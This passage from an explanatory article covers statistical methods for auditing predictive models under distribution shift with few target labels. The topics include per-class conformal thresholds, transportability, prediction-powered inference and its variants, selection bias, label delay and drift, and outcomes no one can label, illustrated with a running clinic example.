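*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* explains that such odds measure only relative performance. If 19 patients in a row recover, the hypothesis that exactly 10% of patients recover beats the hypothesis that some smaller share do by 20 to 1, although both are absurd. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* reports a similar result for models of brain wiring. When the researchers left out the model that had generated the data, the probability concentrated on one or two of the remaining models instead of spreading evenly. These tended to be the models most similar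 to the missing one, which is somewhat reassuring if the list contains a close match.

The remedy is to diagnose enough patients that the data could rule out both assumptions. With 100 positive patients, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a result of 47% would rule out both 75% and 25%.

### Labels for every class

A model that gives prediction sets needs a more demanding audit, because it has to work for each class separately. Han and colleagues assume that each class has a threshold, and that the model includes the class in a case's prediction set if the case scores as typical enough of that class to meet the threshold. The threshold should be just loose enough that the model includes the class for 90% of the cases that belong to it.

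The impossibility result means that, without target labels, the model has to list a class for many atypical inputs in case they belong to it. If 20% of target inputs are atypical, and these might contain half the class or none of it, the model must list the class for at least 80% of them. Leaving out more would miss over 10% of the class if they do contain half of it. If they contain none, the model adds at least 0.16 unnecessary labels to the average set.

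With target labels, the model can set each class's threshold from the scores of known members. The loosest threshold that m members can support is the score of the least typical one, and the chance that even this is too strict is 0.9^m. For 95% confidence in all the thresholds together, Han and colleagues' method needs 74 labels per class when there are 60 classes. With fewer, it lists the class for every case, which is safe but useless. For two classes, sick and healthy, it needs at least 42 labels of each. If only 10% of the second clinic's patients are sick, the clinic would have to diagnose about 420 randomly chosen patients to find 42 sick ones.

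The number of labels needed per class grows in proportion to log K / ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the largest error allowed in each threshold. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate.

One of their experiments uses a collection of recordings of people performing 60 actions, with different people in the source and the target. With thresholds from the source, the list of predicted actions included the right one 88% of the time overall, but only 77% for the worst action. When the target was a different collection with five actions, the figures were 49% overall and almost zero for the worst action. No one could have told from the source thresholds which result to expect.

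A few target labels could also be worse than none. With 19 target labels per action, thresholds set from them in the ordinary way did worse on the weakest tenth of actions than thresholds set from the source. The target thresholds overtook the source thresholds at about 42 labels per action. The method with a guarantee needed sets 4.4 times as large as the ordinary method's at 79 labels per action, and 2.25 times as large at 149.

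Target labels can also show where a model fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses them to train a second model that predicts when an existing classifier is right. In one example, the classifier's chance of being right falls from 100% to 20% as a single feature rises, which overall accuracy would not show.

### Finding out which mechanisms carry over

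Without target labels, partial transportability could only bound a model's error. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) study what a few labels add when the target reuses some of the source's mechanisms. In their example, each case has three digits. Apart from occasional errors in both domains, the label is the first digit minus the second in the source and the third minus the second in the target. No set of digits has a stable relation to the label, but both domains use the same subtraction.

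Someone who knows all this can learn subtraction from the source and apply it to the right digits without any target labels. Without that knowledge, they can build 98 candidate predictors, which differ in how they match up the digits and whether they use the source data, and pick the one that does best on labelled target cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,655 labels are enough to measure the accuracy of all 98 to within 5 points, only a little more than twice the 738 needed for one. Far fewer will do if the right candidate is much better than the rest.

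In simulations with longer chains of operations, the method nearly matched a predictor that knew the true structure after about 5 target cases if the data included the intermediate results, and after about 15 if they included only the final label. In another simulation, the label came from a multiplication that occurred nowhere in the source. The source data didn't help, so the method did only as well as learning from the target labels alone. Pooling the source and target data did clearly worse.

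The theory supports the same distinction. If the mechanism that produces the label may differ in the target domain, the error shrinks only as target labels accumulate, however large the source dataset is. This would apply to the second clinic if the solvent were more harmful to its patients. The fast results also come from simulated data with no hidden common causes, a condition that hospital records seldom meet.

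### Prediction-powered inference

A clinic with few diagnoses usually has many predictions. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both, and its basic formula is

estimate = average prediction for unlabelled cases + average of (label − prediction) for labelled cases

Suppose the second clinic wants to estimate its prevalence and counts every positive test as a prediction of disease. The average prediction is 36%. The clinic diagnoses 100 random patients, of whom 38 test positive and 12 are sick, so the correction is 12% − 38% = −26% and the estimate is 10%. Labels alone would give 12%, but the sample included slightly too many patients who tested positive, and the formula corrects for that.

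Prediction-powered inference uses real target labels to correct its estimate, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are terrible. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method assumes nothing about the quality of the predictions, but the labelled cases must be representative. The method therefore works whether or not the correlation is stable.

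Poor predictions can still make the estimate noisier. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ, which it chooses from the data. At λ = 1 the formula is the one above, and at λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. For the second clinic, with plenty of unlabelled patients, the variance compared with using labels alone would be:

| | True prevalence | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
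| Covariate shift | 35% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Label shift | 10% | 2.36 | 0.86 |

Under label shift, giving the predictions full weight more than doubles the variance. With the best weight λ, the clinic needs 40% fewer diagnoses under covariate shift and 14% fewer under label shift. These savings follow the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. For example, an R² of 0.5 roughly halves the number of labels needed.

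However, the clinic has to estimate λ from the same few labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that this can make the result worse than using the labels alone. For bell-shaped data, tuned predictions beat labels alone only if their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 102. They also tested the method on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, where the correlation was 0.81. With 20 labels, the standard version's confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone. Using half the labels to choose λ and the other half to make the estimate, then swapping the halves, largely fixed this.

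Choosing which cases to label can save more. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) labels more of the cases where the predictions are most uncertain, and also chooses which of several models to run on each case. The betting test by Tenzer and colleagues can benefit even from poor predictions, but only if its assumptions about the shift hold.

### Labels from the wrong patients

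These numbers hold only if the clinic chooses whom to diagnose at random, or by a rule it can correct for. If it deliberately diagnoses 100 positive and 100 negative patients, it can weight the results by 0.36 and 0.64. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops such corrections for labelled and unlabelled cases that differ in their features.

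Such weighting fails if the chance of getting a label depends on the label itself. Suppose label shift holds, so that 25% of positive patients are sick, but the clinic diagnoses only those who return for a second visit. If the sick are nine times as likely to return, 75% of the positive patients it diagnoses will be sick. The clinic would confidently but wrongly conclude that covariate shift holds, and more diagnoses would increase its confidence. Song and colleagues found that this kind of selection biases every method they compared, including using labels alone. They advise researchers to justify representativeness by the study's design, because they largely can't test it from the data.

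### Late labels and moving targets

A label that takes a year to arrive is evidence about last year's patients, so applying it to today's patients requires assuming that the correlation has been stable for a year. The first labels to arrive can also be unrepresentative. A borrower can default on a three-year loan in the second month but will rarely have repaid it by then, so early labels exaggerate the default rate.

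If the target keeps changing, collecting labels for longer doesn't always help. Suppose the clinic diagnoses 50 random patients a week and the model's accuracy may drift by half a point a week. The last 16 weeks provide 800 labels, which give a sampling margin of just under 5 points. But those labels are eight weeks old on average, so drift could add another 4 points of error. Using about 11 weeks of labels minimizes the total margin, at about 8.5 points. To reduce it further, the clinic has to diagnose more patients each week.

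### Outcomes that nobody can label

For outcomes that a decision hides, such as whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial or how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, people use substitutes for the label. Each requires an assumption about the target:

| Substitute | Example | What has to be true in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A related outcome | DNA damage instead of the disease | The damage goes with the disease as often as in the source |
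| Expert opinion | A panel of doctors reads the records | The experts are accurate and don't share the model's mistakes |
| Another model's answers | A language model marks the work | Its error rate is known |
| Similar cases with labels | Defendants whom the judge released | The judge used no unrecorded information that affects the outcome |

Prediction-powered inference can correct the first three, but only with some real labels. Song and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no target labels, but it requires predictions calibrated well enough to carry over from the source, which is close to assuming that P(y|x) is stable.

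It is sometimes possible to collect the missing labels. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, and accept the losses to find out how they repay. A hospital could hardly withhold treatment from high-risk patients to see what happens without it. If the hospital can't observe the relevant outcome for 30% of its patients and makes no assumptions about those outcomes, the model's accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide, however many of the other patients it follows up.
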